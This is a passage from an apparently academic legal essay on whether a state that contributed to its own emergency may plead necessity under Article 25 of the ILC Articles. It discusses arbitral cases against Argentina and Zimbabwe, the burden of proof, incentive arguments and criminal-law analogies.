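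The case summary *Impregilo S.p.A. v. Argentine Republic* records that the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay $21.3 million plus interest, that an application to annul the award failed in 2014, and that a US federal court confirmed it in April 2025. Annulment committees do not correct errors of law, so the award's survival is not an endorsement of the tribunal's view of fault.

In *Urbaser* (2016), Argentina argued that the bar should apply only where a state had contributed to the "principal cause" of the emergency. The ICSID tribunal chose a test even more favourable to Argentina. It accepted that the crisis had both external and internal causes but held that this was not enough to bar the plea. For the bar to apply, the government's acts must either have been "directed towards" a crisis that resulted in the emergency, or have been such that the government "must have known" that its policies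 would have that outcome.

The tribunal accepted that Argentina's policies had made the economy vulnerable over several years, that the country had lacked fiscal discipline, and that its labour and trade policies did not suit its economic situation. These are much the same criticisms as in *Impregilo*. But the tribunal did not consider an emergency on the scale of December 2001 to be the necessary outcome of those policies, so Argentina kept its necessity defence.

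The tribunal also relied on the investors' own behaviour. The bidders for the concession had studied Argentina before committing themselves in early 2000, and they would hardly have invested in a country they expected to collapse. In May 2001 AGBA wrote a letter about its difficulties that did not mention the kind of crisis the investors later blamed on the government. The tribunal reasoned that if domestic policy had been the cause, the danger should have been recognisable by then.

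This is good evidence that the crisis was hard to foresee, but the tribunal also used it to cast doubt on whether Argentina had caused the crisis. A state's policies can cause a crisis even if nobody foresees it. The tribunal found that Argentina's policies had left the economy vulnerable, which suggests that those policies were one of the causes. Its case for excusing Argentina is stronger if it rests only on the lack of foresight.

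The test is also very demanding. Financial crises usually need a trigger, such as a rise in interest rates or a default elsewhere, so a government could almost always argue that its policies did not make an emergency inevitable. The tribunal cited no authority when it set out the test. It also discussed the plea before deciding whether the emergency measures had breached the treaty, so its conclusion on the plea would matter only if they had.

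Even so, the comparison with *Impregilo* isolates the effect of the legal standard better than the earlier Argentine cases do. Both tribunals accepted that the crisis was grave and that Argentina had managed its finances badly, but they disagreed about how blameworthy a contribution must be.

### Zimbabwe's farm occupations

In *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), foreign landowners brought claims over farms that settlers and war veterans had occupied. Manton reports that the tribunal found the government had been "directly assisting and supporting" the occupiers. The tribunal concluded that Zimbabwe had contributed to its economic decline and had been "one of the primary instigators" of the situation that led to the peril it pleaded.

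The government had encouraged the farm occupations that added to the disorder. Unlike Argentina's policies, that encouragement could not be described as a reasonable economic policy that failed through bad luck.

Manton treats the case as an example of a state that deliberately created its own emergency. This matters to his argument because he would bar the plea only where a state intended the emergency or knew that it was virtually certain. But by his own account, the government backed the occupations to win political support, which shows that it intended the occupations but not necessarily an emergency. If the peril was disorder on the farms, the government must have known that it would follow, but if it was economic decline, one would need more evidence of what officials expected.

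Zimbabwe would probably have lost under most of the standards, so the case does not show which one is correct. The plea also failed on another condition, because the tribunal found that Zimbabwe's conduct amounted to racial discrimination and so had impaired an essential interest of the international community.

### A government that took the standard advice

Suppose a state called Midland lets its banks borrow freely abroad. International lenders recommend the policy, and so do 38 of the 40 economists the government consults. The other two warn that foreign lenders might all leave at the same time.

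Eight years later they do, the banks fail, and Midland can no longer pay for imported medicine. It freezes payments to foreign investors for four months, in breach of a treaty. Economists later establish that the banks would have survived the same shock if they had borrowed at home. Midland meets every other condition in Article 25.

Under **bare causation**, Midland loses. Its policy was an important cause of the emergency, so the requirement of a substantial contribution does not help.

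Under a **negligence** standard, Midland can very probably still plead necessity, because a reasonable government may follow the advice of 38 economists out of 40. The result is the same under **recklessness**, because Midland knew of the risk from the two warnings but had good reason to take it on the evidence available. Midland can also still plead necessity under **knowledge** and **intent**, because it did not know that the banks would fail and did not want them to.

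To separate the higher standards, the facts have to change:

| What is different | Most demanding standard under which Midland loses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Bare causation |
| The regulator never checks how much the banks owe abroad, though regulators elsewhere do so every month | Negligence |
| In the sixth year the central bank reports a one-in-three chance of collapse, and the finance minister shelves the report until after an election | Recklessness |
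| The report describes collapse as practically certain, and the minister still shelves it | Knowledge |
| The minister hastens the collapse in order to escape the treaty | Intent |

The best argument for ignoring fault is that the investors miss the same four months of payments in every version, and they are equally innocent whether the minister was unlucky or dishonest. But the hospitals are also equally short of medicine, and a rule that ignores fault treats the government that took the best available advice like the one that wanted the crisis.

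The *Urbaser* test and Manton's would bar Midland's plea only in the last two versions. Both would allow the plea where the minister shelved the first report, since a one-in-three chance is far from certainty. That is hard to accept, because the minister knew of a grave danger, had time to reduce it and chose not to for the sake of an election. The *Impregilo* approach would bar the plea in that version, but it might also bar it in the original version, depending on what "ill-conceived" means.

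Argentina's position differed from Midland's. In Urbaser's ICSID case, Argentina argued that it had adopted every recommendation of the international institutions and that the IMF had later accepted responsibility for its mistaken advice. But Argentina had also repeatedly missed its deficit targets, so expert support is a better defence of the fixed exchange rate than of the deficits. Under a negligence standard, a tribunal could reasonably have decided the case either way.

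Any standard that requires more than causation also raises the question of whose mind counts. Sloane concedes that it is anthropomorphic to speak of a state's *mens rea* (guilty mind). In Midland, the central bank may know of a danger that the cabinet never hears about, and a new government may take office before the banks fail. Negligence is the easiest of the fault standards to apply here, because a tribunal can ask what a competent government would have done with the information its agencies held, without deciding what any particular minister believed.

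### Can "substantial" do the work of fault?

According to Manton, most of the tribunals that ruled against Argentina did not consider fault and asked only whether its contribution was substantial. The ILC's commentary on necessity gives this approach some support, since it mentions the size of the contribution but not carelessness or intent.

But a state can contribute a lot to an emergency without being at fault, or contribute only a little but do so maliciously. Midland's original policy was one of the main reasons its banks failed, though nobody could fairly blame the government for adopting it. Suppose instead that a foreign shock has already brought the banks to the edge of failure, and a minister who wants to escape the treaty spreads a false rumour that slightly increases withdrawals. A tribunal that considers only the size of the contribution would bar the plea in the first case and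 might allow it in the second. If the bar is meant to stop states from profiting from their own wrongs, both results would be wrong.

Judging the state's contribution by size alone also makes it easier for a tribunal to leave its real reasons unstated. According to Manton, the tribunal in *EDF v. Argentina* (2012) relied on little more than a former president's concession in a newspaper column to conclude that Argentina's contribution was clear or "far from negligible", a lower threshold than "substantial". Without a test for the quality of the state's conduct, an arbitrator's disapproval of a policy can easily become the reason for calling its effects substantial. The *Enron* committee made much the same objection when an economist's disapproval replaced a legal test.

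A test that ignores fault also gives governments less guidance. A finance ministry can assess whether a policy is reasonable on the present evidence, but it cannot know whether a tribunal will consider the policy a large cause of some future crisis.

A better rule would bar the plea only if the state contributed substantially to the emergency and was at least negligent. This would protect a government that followed sound advice, but not one whose minister shelved the report. It would also address the *Impregilo* tribunal's concern, because negligence can be proved without showing an underhanded motive.

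Neither Article 25 nor its commentary requires the state to have been at fault, so the wording would support a tribunal that declined to consider fault. If a tribunal did consider it, it would have to judge each policy by what officials could have known when they adopted it, which may have been decades before the emergency and under a different government.

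## How far back does the inquiry go, and who must prove contribution?

Article 25(2)(b) sets no time limit on the conduct that can bar a plea of necessity, and tribunals have counted policies that were ten or more years old. It also does not specify who must prove that the state contributed. The two gaps compound each other, because a state that has to prove it did not contribute substantially to its emergency will struggle to do so when the inquiry covers a decade of its policies.

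### No starting date

The article's only test is whether the state "has contributed", and the commentary adds no time limit. Diamond found that no tribunal had considered whether the rule limits the period, or whether a contribution becomes "merely incidental or peripheral" as it ages. Tribunals have gone back as far as they found useful. The *Enron* tribunal counted problems that had built up "for a decade", and the *Impregilo* tribunal counted policies from several years before the crisis. In Hungary's case, the International Court of Justice started with a treaty signed twelve years before Hungary stopped work.

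Causes also have no natural starting point. The ICSID tribunal in *LG&E* remarked that Argentina had spent more time in declared emergencies than out of them since 1901. In such a country, a measure that ends one crisis easily becomes a cause of the next, as Argentina's fixed exchange rate did.

Almost any emergency has some domestic causes if the inquiry goes back far enough. Even in an earthquake, the previous thirty years of building rules help determine how many hospitals survive. Diamond quotes Sloane's remark that cases in which the state has not contributed "to some extent" will be rare. The ILC's requirement that a contribution be substantial should exclude minor influences, but many minor influences can add up to a large one over thirty years.

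Suppose a state has a single fuel terminal on a low-lying coast:

- **1985:** The government builds the terminal there because the land is cheap.
- **2004:** A later government cancels a planned sea wall.
- **2016:** A survey finds that the ground is sinking and that a strong storm could flood the terminal. The government files the report and does nothing.
- **2022:** A storm floods the terminal. To keep hospital generators running, the state seizes a foreign company's fuel in breach of a treaty.

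If the wall would have held, each of the three earlier decisions was necessary for the emergency to happen. A tribunal could still narrow the inquiry in several ways.

A tribunal could exclude the 1985 decision as too remote. Later governments had 37 years to move or protect the terminal, so their decisions explain more of what happened. That is a better reason than the decision's age alone, since the terminal's location mattered as much in 2022 as it had in 1985.

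A tribunal could also ask whether some later event broke the link between the state's conduct and the emergency. The storm did not break that link, because the wall was meant to stop storms. But if an earthquake had lowered the coast by two metres the day before the storm, the planned wall would have been useless, and the decision to cancel it would hardly have mattered.

The most promising limit is to count a state's conduct only from when the danger became recognisable, which in this example was probably 2016. The *Urbaser* tribunal reasoned similarly when it asked whether anyone in 2000 or early 2001 could have foreseen Argentina's collapse. This limit does not determine how careless the state must have been.

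It would also reduce the problem of hindsight. *Necessity 20 Years On* (Paddeu and Waibel 2022) criticises investment tribunals for judging necessity with knowledge that the state did not have. A long period of inquiry makes this harder to avoid, because the tribunal already knows which of a government's many policies turned out to matter. But "recognisable" should cover what a competent government would have discovered, because otherwise the state with the sinking terminal would have had a stronger plea if it had never commissioned the survey.

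### New governments and old mistakes

The bar applies if "the State" has contributed, and a state remains the same legal person when its government changes. A new government therefore inherits its predecessor's contribution, however little time it has had to act. According to the ICSID decision in *LG&E*, Eduardo Duhalde became president of Argentina on 1 January 2002, and the Emergency Law took effect five days later. Although his administration had only just taken office when it broke the promises to investors, several tribunals held the policies of the 1990s against Argentina.

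Counting a previous government's conduct against its successor is harsh, but it would be worse to let a state recover its defence whenever it elects a new government. Investors and other states have no control over who governs a country, and a new government keeps the benefit of its predecessors' treaties and loans. The Articles go further when a rebellion succeeds, because Article 10 makes the state responsible for what the rebels did before they took power.

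The more serious objection concerns incentives. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, explains that the bar is meant to prevent moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. But the ministers who create a crisis have often left office before anyone pleads necessity, and their successors cannot change what those ministers did.

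Disregarding what earlier governments did would further weaken the incentive to prevent emergencies, since a government could leave one to its successor without legal consequences for the state. A tribunal can instead consider what the new government did in the time it had. Duhalde's administration had no real chance to repair the public finances in five days, but a government that ignores a known danger for six years adds its own omission to whatever it inherited.

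The reference to "the State" also limits whose conduct counts. Under the ordinary rules on attribution, a state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, courts and provinces, but not generally for that of private companies. If private banks borrow too much abroad, their borrowing is not the state's contribution, although a regulator's failure to supervise them may be. A tribunal that blames a crisis on a country's debt therefore needs to separate public from private borrowing.

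### Making an emergency worse

The *National Grid* tribunal found that Argentina's conduct during the crisis had made the effects of the crisis worse. Diamond describes this finding as unique among the related cases. The *LG&E* tribunal had counted Argentina's conduct during the crisis in its favour.

The facts in the ICSID tribunal's *LG&E* decision are less favourable to Argentina than that conclusion suggests. The tribunal wrote that the decree restricting bank withdrawals "triggered widespread social discontent", followed by violent protests and looting in which dozens of people died. It treated this disorder as part of the emergency that excused Argentina, but did not ask whether the decree had contributed to it.

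Argentina may have had a good answer, since the banks had lost a quarter of their deposits in three months and might have failed without the restrictions, causing even worse disorder. But the tribunal needed to consider that argument before finding no serious evidence of contribution.

Whether such conduct can count depends on when it happened. A situation of necessity must exist when the state breaches its obligation, so anything the state did before then can have contributed to that situation, even if the emergency had already begun. Conduct after the breach cannot have contributed to it. The breach itself should not count either, because otherwise a state could not plead necessity for any emergency measure with harmful side effects. The bank restrictions could therefore have counted against Argentina when it pleaded necessity for the Emergency Law, but the harm done by the Emergency Law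 could not.

Continuing breaches are more complicated. In the earlier example, Upland withheld river water from Lowland for three weeks while it dug out its capital's wells. If careless repairs then wrecked the pumps, Upland would have to withhold water for another three weeks. It could still plead necessity for the first three weeks, because it did not contribute to the original emergency, but by the fourth week it would have helped create the situation it was pleading. A tribunal could allow the plea for the first period and reject it for the second, much as the *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina only between two dates.

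Tribunals should be slow to use this reasoning against decisions made under pressure. Argentina's government drafted the Emergency Law in six days. Few governments could defend every choice made in such a week if a tribunal compared it with the best option economists identified years later.

### When is doing nothing a contribution?

In Hungary's case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state can contribute by omission. But every government fails to do many things that would reduce some future danger. A tribunal therefore needs a test for which omissions count, and the most obvious is whether the state had a legal duty to act.

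For example, when police fail to protect someone, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate artificial intelligence, discusses this test and argues that the duty to protect life has since expanded to cover grave risks that remain uncertain. A state can violate the right to life even if the threat never materialises.

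If a state can breach a duty to prepare without any harm following, proving the breach does not by itself prove that the state contributed to an emergency.

#### Pandemics

Diamond argues that the contribution bar makes it virtually impossible to plead necessity in a pandemic. He begins with the International Health Regulations, which require members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to monitor disease, report outbreaks that might spread internationally and maintain the capacity to respond. Once a pandemic begins, states must base their health measures on science and WHO guidance, and report certain travel restrictions to the WHO. The two main UN human rights covenants add duties concerning life, health, freedom of movement and discrimination.

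Diamond sees nothing to prevent a tribunal from treating a breach of any of these duties as prima facie evidence of contribution, which is enough unless the state rebuts it. Citing the WHO, he says that states generally do not meet their preparedness duties. Preparing also takes many years, because governments have to pass emergency laws, write plans and stockpile equipment. A claimant could therefore look for failures in almost any period.

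His argument is strongest for duties meant to prevent the emergency the state later pleads. The principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong clearly applies to a state that illegally neglected its disease surveillance.

But many breaches do not cause the emergency. If a government closes its border without telling the WHO, its failure to report does not leave hospitals short of ventilators. A discriminatory quarantine wrongs the people it confines, whether or not it affects the spread of the disease. Poor surveillance in a remote province may make no difference if the virus arrives through the capital's airport.

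A tribunal should ask what would have been different if the state had complied with its earlier duty. Suppose hospitals need 40 million masks over two months, and the state has none, so it seizes 40 million from a foreign company in breach of a treaty. If the state had a duty to stockpile 5 million masks, it would have been 35 million short even if it had complied. Its failure contributed to the shortage, but arguably only peripherally. If the duty had been to stockpile 38 million, the failure would account for nearly the whole shortage.

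Diamond is right that a pandemic would give claimants a long list of breaches to choose from. But his conclusion that the plea is virtually impossible holds only if tribunals either ignore what the breaches caused or make the state prove that they caused nothing. That is a reasonable worry, given how little the Court explained Hungary's contribution, but Article 25 does not require tribunals to do either.

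#### Cyberattacks

Lahmann imagines malicious software raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline until the pipe is hours from bursting. Investigators trace the attack to a server near Moscow, which Norway could disable remotely. Doing so might violate Russian sovereignty, but Norway could plead necessity without first proving that Russia was behind the attack. Now suppose a Norwegian state agency ran the pipeline and had ignored a routine software update that would have kept the attackers out.

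According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to international law on cyber operations, a "mere failure to take preventive measures" does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds the experts' reasons unclear. In 2004 the UN General Assembly listed eleven elements of protection for critical information systems, and states have since repeatedly affirmed that they should secure their own networks. Lahmann would treat compliance with these standards as one factor in deciding whether a state contributed substantially, even though some are voluntary.

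The attacker's deliberate act does not relieve the state of responsibility for its poor security. The purpose of security is to stop attackers, so an attack does not break the causal link, just as a storm does not break it when a government has cancelled a sea wall.

In some ways a tribunal would find a cyberattack easier to assess than a pandemic. Investigators may be able to establish how the attackers got in and whether an update would have stopped them. But the legal baseline is weaker, because a state that disregards a voluntary standard has not necessarily broken the law. Lahmann adds that, without a requirement of fault, poorer states would be in a worse legal position than rich ones. A tribunal could account for this by asking what each state could afford. Almost any government can install a free update, but many cannot pay for round-the-clock network monitoring.

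The *Tallinn Manual*'s position is reasonable if "mere failure" means an ordinary lapse. It is much harder to defend when a government knew its pipeline was vulnerable and left it that way for years, because the Court expressly included omissions in its finding against Hungary.

### Who must prove it?

The *LG&E* tribunal counted it against the investors that they had "not proved" that Argentina contributed to the crisis. Diamond objects that this contradicts the ILC's position. He cites a 1999 report by James Crawford, which puts the onus on the state that pleads a defence "to justify or excuse its conduct".

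The ILC's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations collection of materials on state responsibility, uses almost the same words. The claimant must first prove that the other state is responsible for a breach, but the onus shifts to that state once it relies on a defence such as necessity. Often only that state fully knows the facts that might excuse it. A gas company, for example, has no access to the cabinet papers that show why a government ran a deficit.

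This does not completely settle who must prove contribution. The same paragraph begins by stating that the Articles do not deal with the burden of proof, and it discusses the six defences in general terms. The wording of Article 25 also gives the *LG&E* approach some support. Article 25(1) sets out what a state needs to plead necessity, while Article 25(2) removes the plea "if" the state contributed, so one could argue that a claimant who relies on this exception should have to prove it.

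The Court's judgment against Hungary instead supports Crawford's view, because it listed non-contribution among the conditions that must be "cumulatively satisfied". Crawford's view therefore has more authority behind it. Its drawback is that the state must prove that it did not contribute to the emergency at any point in a period with no fixed beginning.

Suppose an investor lists ten government policies from the past decade. The evidence suggests that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal decides on the balance of probabilities, so a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

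| Who bears the burden | What that party must show | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor | A particular policy contributed substantially | 10% for each policy | The state keeps its plea |
| The state | None of the ten policies did | 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% | The state loses its plea |
| The state, if only five policies fall within the period | None of the five did | 0.9⁵, or about 59% | The state keeps its plea |

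The evidence about each policy is the same in every row, but the state loses only when it bears the burden and the tribunal looks back over the whole decade. In practice, a government's policies are related, which weakens the effect, but each additional year still gives the state more to disprove.

The burden of proof matters most when a crisis has both domestic and foreign causes. According to the research institute IISD, the *National Grid* tribunal was not convinced that external factors alone had caused Argentina's crisis. A state that had to prove this would almost always fail. Under the *LG&E* approach, the investor has to show that domestic causes were important, and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The *National Grid* tribunal also identified the policies that had made Argentina vulnerable, so it did not rely on the burden alone.

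A fairer approach would require the claimant to identify a specific act or omission and produce some evidence connecting it to the emergency. The state would then have to show that its contribution was minor or that the emergency would have happened anyway. The final burden of proof would fall on the state because it has access to the government's files, but it would not have to defend every policy it had ever adopted.

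Good records would help a state meet that burden. Lahmann proposes that a state that prepared a plan for cyber emergencies and followed it step by step should get the benefit of the doubt about whether its response was the only way to deal with the emergency. The plan would also help the state rebut an accusation that it had failed to prepare.

Uncertainty about who caused what matters less when a tribunal can divide responsibility. Gülçür (2026), in *The Unexplained Discount*, observes that investment tribunals regularly reduce damages when an investor's misconduct contributed to its loss, but rarely explain how they arrive at the figure. An error about the investor's share changes only the amount awarded, whereas an error about a state's contribution can decide whether it can plead necessity at all.

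## Should creating an emergency cost a state the whole defence?

A state that creates an emergency to escape an obligation should lose the defence of necessity. A complete bar is much harder to justify for a state that was merely careless. Making that state pay for the harm would also give it a reason to prevent emergencies, without obliging it to let its own people suffer once one has begun. But international law has no settled rule requiring a state to pay if its plea succeeds.

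### The case for a complete bar

The argument for the bar has four steps:

1. A state should not profit from its own wrong.
2. States should have a reason to prevent emergencies.
3. A government should not be able to use an emergency as a pretext for breaking an obligation it dislikes.
4. Taking the whole defence away from any state that contributed substantially to its emergency is the right way to achieve these aims.

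Few people would quarrel with the aims, but it is not obvious that they require a state to lose the defence completely.

The maxim about profiting from one's own wrong has a respectable source in the *Chorzów Factory* case, which Diamond cites. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia. When Germany claimed compensation, Poland objected that the owners should have gone to a different tribunal. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the objection in 1927, because the unlawful way Poland took the factory had prevented the owners from using that tribunal.

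That principle fits necessity only loosely. Poland had illegally obstructed its opponent, whereas a state that pleads necessity has usually made its own obligation harder to perform. Upland, unlike Poland, may also have broken no obligation to anyone by piling quarry waste on its own hillside. If so, the principle does not explain why Upland should lose its defence.

Such a state may also profit little. Manton points out that the state pleading necessity is typically the main victim of its emergency, as Argentina was. A successful plea spares the state from paying its treaty partners, but still leaves it much worse off than if the crisis had never happened.

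A principle about fairness would support the bar better than one about wrongs, but it covers only who should pay for a loss. If one of two parties has to bear a loss, it seems fair to choose the party that helped to create the danger, even if it did nothing illegal. So Upland should not leave Lowland's farmers to pay for the collapse of Upland's waste heap. If Upland keeps the water and compensates the farmers, though, the principle does not require it to lose its defence as well.

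The worry about pretexts supports a narrower contribution bar. A state that invents an emergency already fails the ordinary conditions for necessity, because it faces no grave and imminent peril. Those conditions do not exclude a plea based on a real emergency that a government created on purpose, so some version of the contribution bar has to.

Van Aaken (2015), in *On the Necessity of Necessity Measures*, thinks it highly unlikely that a state would partly freeze its citizens' bank accounts only to escape its obligations to foreign investors. This is a convincing reason to doubt that governments would create financial crises for that purpose, since such crises harm governments as well as investors. It is less convincing for emergencies in which the government can expect others to suffer most, such as an unpopular minority or the people of a remote province.

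A bar that covers every substantial contribution to an emergency would deny the defence to many honest governments in order to exclude a few dishonest ones. One could still defend it by arguing that bad intentions are hard to prove. A government that engineers a crisis will not write down its reasons, so a bar limited to deliberate creation would miss some of the worst cases. But courts regularly infer intent from what people did and knew, and a tribunal could do the same with a state.

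### What the incentive argument supports

In *Economic "Necessity" in International Law* (2015), the law professor Alan Sykes illustrates the problem of incentives with *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 American case. A boat owner kept a vessel tied to someone else's dock during a severe storm, and the vessel damaged the dock. The court accepted the decision to stay but made the owner pay for the damage. An owner who expects to pay has a reason to be cautious about going out in doubtful weather and to consider whether saving the boat is worth the harm to the dock.

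Another way to discourage recklessness would be to take away the right to use the dock if the owner's negligence helped cause the danger. Sykes describes Article 25 as a "hard-line approach" of this general kind.

Suppose a state can spend 2 units on precautions that cut the chance of a crisis from 30 to 10 per cent. In a crisis it would break a treaty, which would cost its treaty partners 20. The units could be hundreds of millions of dollars. For now, the example ignores what the crisis would cost the state itself.

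Precautions reduce the partners' expected loss from 0.30 × 20 = 6 to 0.10 × 20 = 2. They save the partners 4 and cost 2, so they are worth taking. But a state that can break the treaty without bearing its partners' loss would gain nothing by spending 2 on precautions. If it has to bear that loss, its expected cost is 6 without precautions and 2 + 2 = 4 with them, so it will take them.

This is a good argument for making the state pay, but not yet for forbidding the breach. Suppose that keeping the treaty during the crisis would cost the state's population 50. The possible rules then compare as follows:

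| Rule in a crisis | State's expected cost without precautions | State's expected cost with precautions | Expected cost to everyone, given what the state chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may break the treaty and pay nothing | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| It may break the treaty but must pay for the loss | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| It must keep the treaty, and does | 15 | 7 | 7 |

The state has the strongest incentive to take precautions if it must keep the treaty no matter what, because precautions then save it 8. But on these numbers, this rule also does the most harm overall, more even than letting the state break the treaty without compensation. Precautions sometimes fail, and each time they do, the population loses 50 to spare the partners 20.

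In practice, the contribution bar will often work like breach with payment. A state facing a loss of 50 will break the treaty, lose its plea and owe its partners 20. But it reaches the better outcome only by disobeying the law, because a state without a defence must stop a continuing breach, however much it would lose by stopping. After the waste heap collapsed, Upland would have had to release its water to Lowland while its own capital ran dry. A rule of breach with payment would allow Upland to keep the water if it paid compensation.

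The incentive argument is weaker once the state's own losses are included. If a crisis would also cost its people 100, the precautions would save them 0.20 × 100 = 20, ten times what the precautions cost. A government that cares about its people would take these precautions without the threat of liability. Liability would change its decision only for precautions costing between 20 and 24, which cost more than they save its own people but less than they save its people and its partners together.

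Governments do not always act in their people's interest. Manton quotes Sykes's observation that the officials responsible for imprudent policies often do not directly bear the costs, which fall mostly on ordinary citizens. But a minister willing to risk the savings of millions of voters seems unlikely to be deterred by a possible arbitration ten years later.

The bar also rewards care only if tribunals can tell careful states from careless ones. Suppose they find a substantial contribution half the time, whether or not the state took precautions. Without precautions, the state expects to pay half of 6, or 3. With them, it spends 2 and expects to pay half of 2, for a total of 3, so it gains nothing by being careful. The opposite findings about Argentina suggest that this problem arises in practice.

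A rule that always requires payment avoids this problem, because the tribunal does not have to decide who caused the emergency. Sykes makes a similar point about negligence rules in general. The information a court needs to judge someone's earlier decisions may be expensive or impossible to obtain, which counts in favour of strict liability.

### A population that did not cause the crisis

Almost every state will have contributed something to its own emergency, and Sloane doubts that international tribunals can consistently judge how much each state was at fault. National courts can work out degrees of fault over many cases, with the help of appeals and binding precedents, but international law mostly lacks both.

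The ILC's requirement that a contribution be substantial protects a state that played only a trivial part in causing the emergency, but it does not make tribunals more consistent. It also leaves open whether a state that contributed substantially should lose the defence entirely.

Sarah Heathcote, an international lawyer who wrote a handbook chapter on necessity, warns in a passage quoted by Sloane that a state might be unable to plead necessity to save its population's lives because it had contributed to the situation. Sloane considers this result absurd. He gives the example of NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia. Some scholars thought years of inept Western policy had helped bring it about, and Sloane asks whether that policy should have ruled out an intervention that would save thousands of lives.

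Kosovo is an awkward example, because the International Law Commission says that Article 25 does not cover whether forcible humanitarian intervention is lawful. But the objection does not depend on the use of force. Suppose a health ministry ignores an outbreak until it becomes an epidemic, and the government then seizes a foreign company's medicine in breach of a treaty. The patients are not responsible for the ministry's failure, and they need the medicine just as much as they would if the ministry had done its job.

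Defenders of the bar can reply that losing the defence makes a state liable but does not stop it from acting. The government can still seize the medicine, treat the patients and pay the company later. This is a strong reply, and it makes Heathcote's scenario less alarming.

Still, calling the seizure wrongful has practical effects beyond the money Upland owes. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act can be responsible too, so a neighbour might refuse to fly the medicine in. Lowland, as the injured state, may be entitled to take countermeasures, such as suspending a promise to sell Upland electricity while Upland's engineers are still digging out the wells. A government that takes its legal obligations seriously might also hesitate when it most needs to act.

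Heathcote's objection is limited because the people in the other state are usually innocent too. The needs of Upland's capital are a reason to let Upland keep the water, but not to make Lowland's farmers bear the loss.

### How criminal law treats people who cause their own emergencies

Criminal courts have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, gives the example of a camper van whose faulty muffler starts a forest fire. The driver burns a strip of land to stop the fire from spreading and is charged with arson. The driver would normally have a defence of "lesser evils", which applies when an act prevents a greater harm than it causes.

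At the time, Colorado allowed that defence only if the situation had arisen through "no conduct of the actor". Under that wording, the driver loses the defence even if nobody could have known about the muffler. Robinson objects that a person who blamelessly causes an emergency is no more to blame than one who had no part in it. This is also the best objection to applying the contribution bar regardless of fault.

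Other American states took the defence away only from people who were at fault in creating the emergency. Robinson thinks this is better but still too crude, because someone who carelessly started the forest fire would be guilty of intentional arson for burning the firebreak, just like someone who started it on purpose.

He also asks whether the driver must have been careless about the muffler, the risk of a spark, the risk of a forest fire, or the risk of a fire so large that someone would have to burn a firebreak. The same difficulty arises with states. Argentina, for example, may have been careless about its deficits without being careless about the possibility that it would have to break its promises to gas companies.

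The Model Penal Code, an influential model statute completed by the American Law Institute in 1962, takes a graded approach in section 3.02(2). A person who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency loses the defence only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. If the driver negligently caused the emergency, a court could convict the driver of an offence of negligence, if one exists, but not of intentional arson. The section refers only to recklessness and negligence, so it is less helpful about people who create emergencies on purpose.

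German law has two necessity defences. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that protects an interest substantially more important than the one it harms. It does not automatically exclude people who caused the danger, though a court can consider their role in causing it when weighing the interests. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to escape a danger to life, limb or liberty, even if the act does not protect a more important interest. The excuse is unavailable to people who could reasonably have been expected to bear the danger, for instance because they caused it, but the court may then reduce their sentence.

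German law is therefore stricter about self-created danger when it merely excuses an act than when the act prevented much greater harm. Article 25 is closer to section 34, because the state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other side. Unlike section 34, however, Article 25 automatically excludes the defence if the state contributed to the emergency.

Robinson proposes treating the two stages separately. The driver keeps the defence for burning the firebreak, because by then burning it was the right thing to do. The driver may still be liable for the earlier conduct that made it necessary, depending on his or her state of mind at that earlier time. Someone who lit the forest fire as an excuse to burn a neighbour's field would be guilty of intentional arson, while someone who was careless about the muffler would be guilty of a carelessness offence at most.

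In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2021) agrees that a person can be culpable at the earlier time and blameless at the later one. He sees no theoretical puzzle in this and thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to the right answer. Robinson is less satisfied with the Code, because it too leaves unclear what the person must have been careless about.

| Rule | The defence for the later act | What the person or state may still face |
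|---|---|---|
| Article 25(2)(b) | Lost after a substantial contribution | Full reparation |
| Colorado's rule, as worded | Lost after any contribution | Conviction for the full offence |
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02(2) | Lost only for charges that match the earlier fault | Conviction for an offence of recklessness or negligence |
| German Criminal Code, section 34 | Not automatically lost | Liability for any separate earlier offence |
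| German Criminal Code, section 35 | Usually lost | Conviction, perhaps with a lower sentence |
| Robinson's proposal | Kept | Liability for the earlier conduct, according to fault |

Article 25(2)(b) is the harshest of these apart from Colorado's rule, but Robinson's approach is hard to copy directly. It works in criminal law because it can rely on offences of recklessness and negligence, whereas international law has no general offence of mismanaging a country. If Upland keeps its defence for withholding the water, and dumping the quarry waste broke no obligation to Lowland, then Lowland gets nothing.

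A tribunal might close the gap by finding in the water treaty an implied promise that Upland would not carelessly make itself unable to deliver. Upland would then have broken the treaty by dumping the waste but not by keeping the water. This would apply Robinson's idea faithfully, but many treaties would not support that reading.

Robinson mentions another solution, from the criminal lawyer George Fletcher. People at fault in causing an emergency would keep the defence but have to pay civil compensation for the harm. That would be easier to apply to states, since most claims against them already end in an order to pay rather than a punishment.

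### Could a state keep its defence and pay?

Article 27(b) provides that pleading necessity is "without prejudice to" the question of compensation for material loss. The International Law Commission explains that otherwise a state might shift the burden of protecting its own interests onto an innocent state. But the article does not create a duty to pay or specify when payment is due. The Commission expected the states concerned to agree on compensation, which offers little help once they are in court.

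Manton recounts that in 1980 Stephen Schwebel, an American member of the ILC, proposed a firmer rule, under which a state pleading necessity would have to bear the resulting burdens and fully compensate the innocent party. The ILC did not adopt his clause. Roberto Ago preferred to judge each case on its merits, with full compensation in some and perhaps none in others.

International law does not clearly require a state that pleads necessity to pay compensation. If necessity makes an act lawful, there is no wrong to repair. *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* concludes that a tribunal therefore needs a separate legal source to order compensation. The states whose pleas it discusses all denied owing any.

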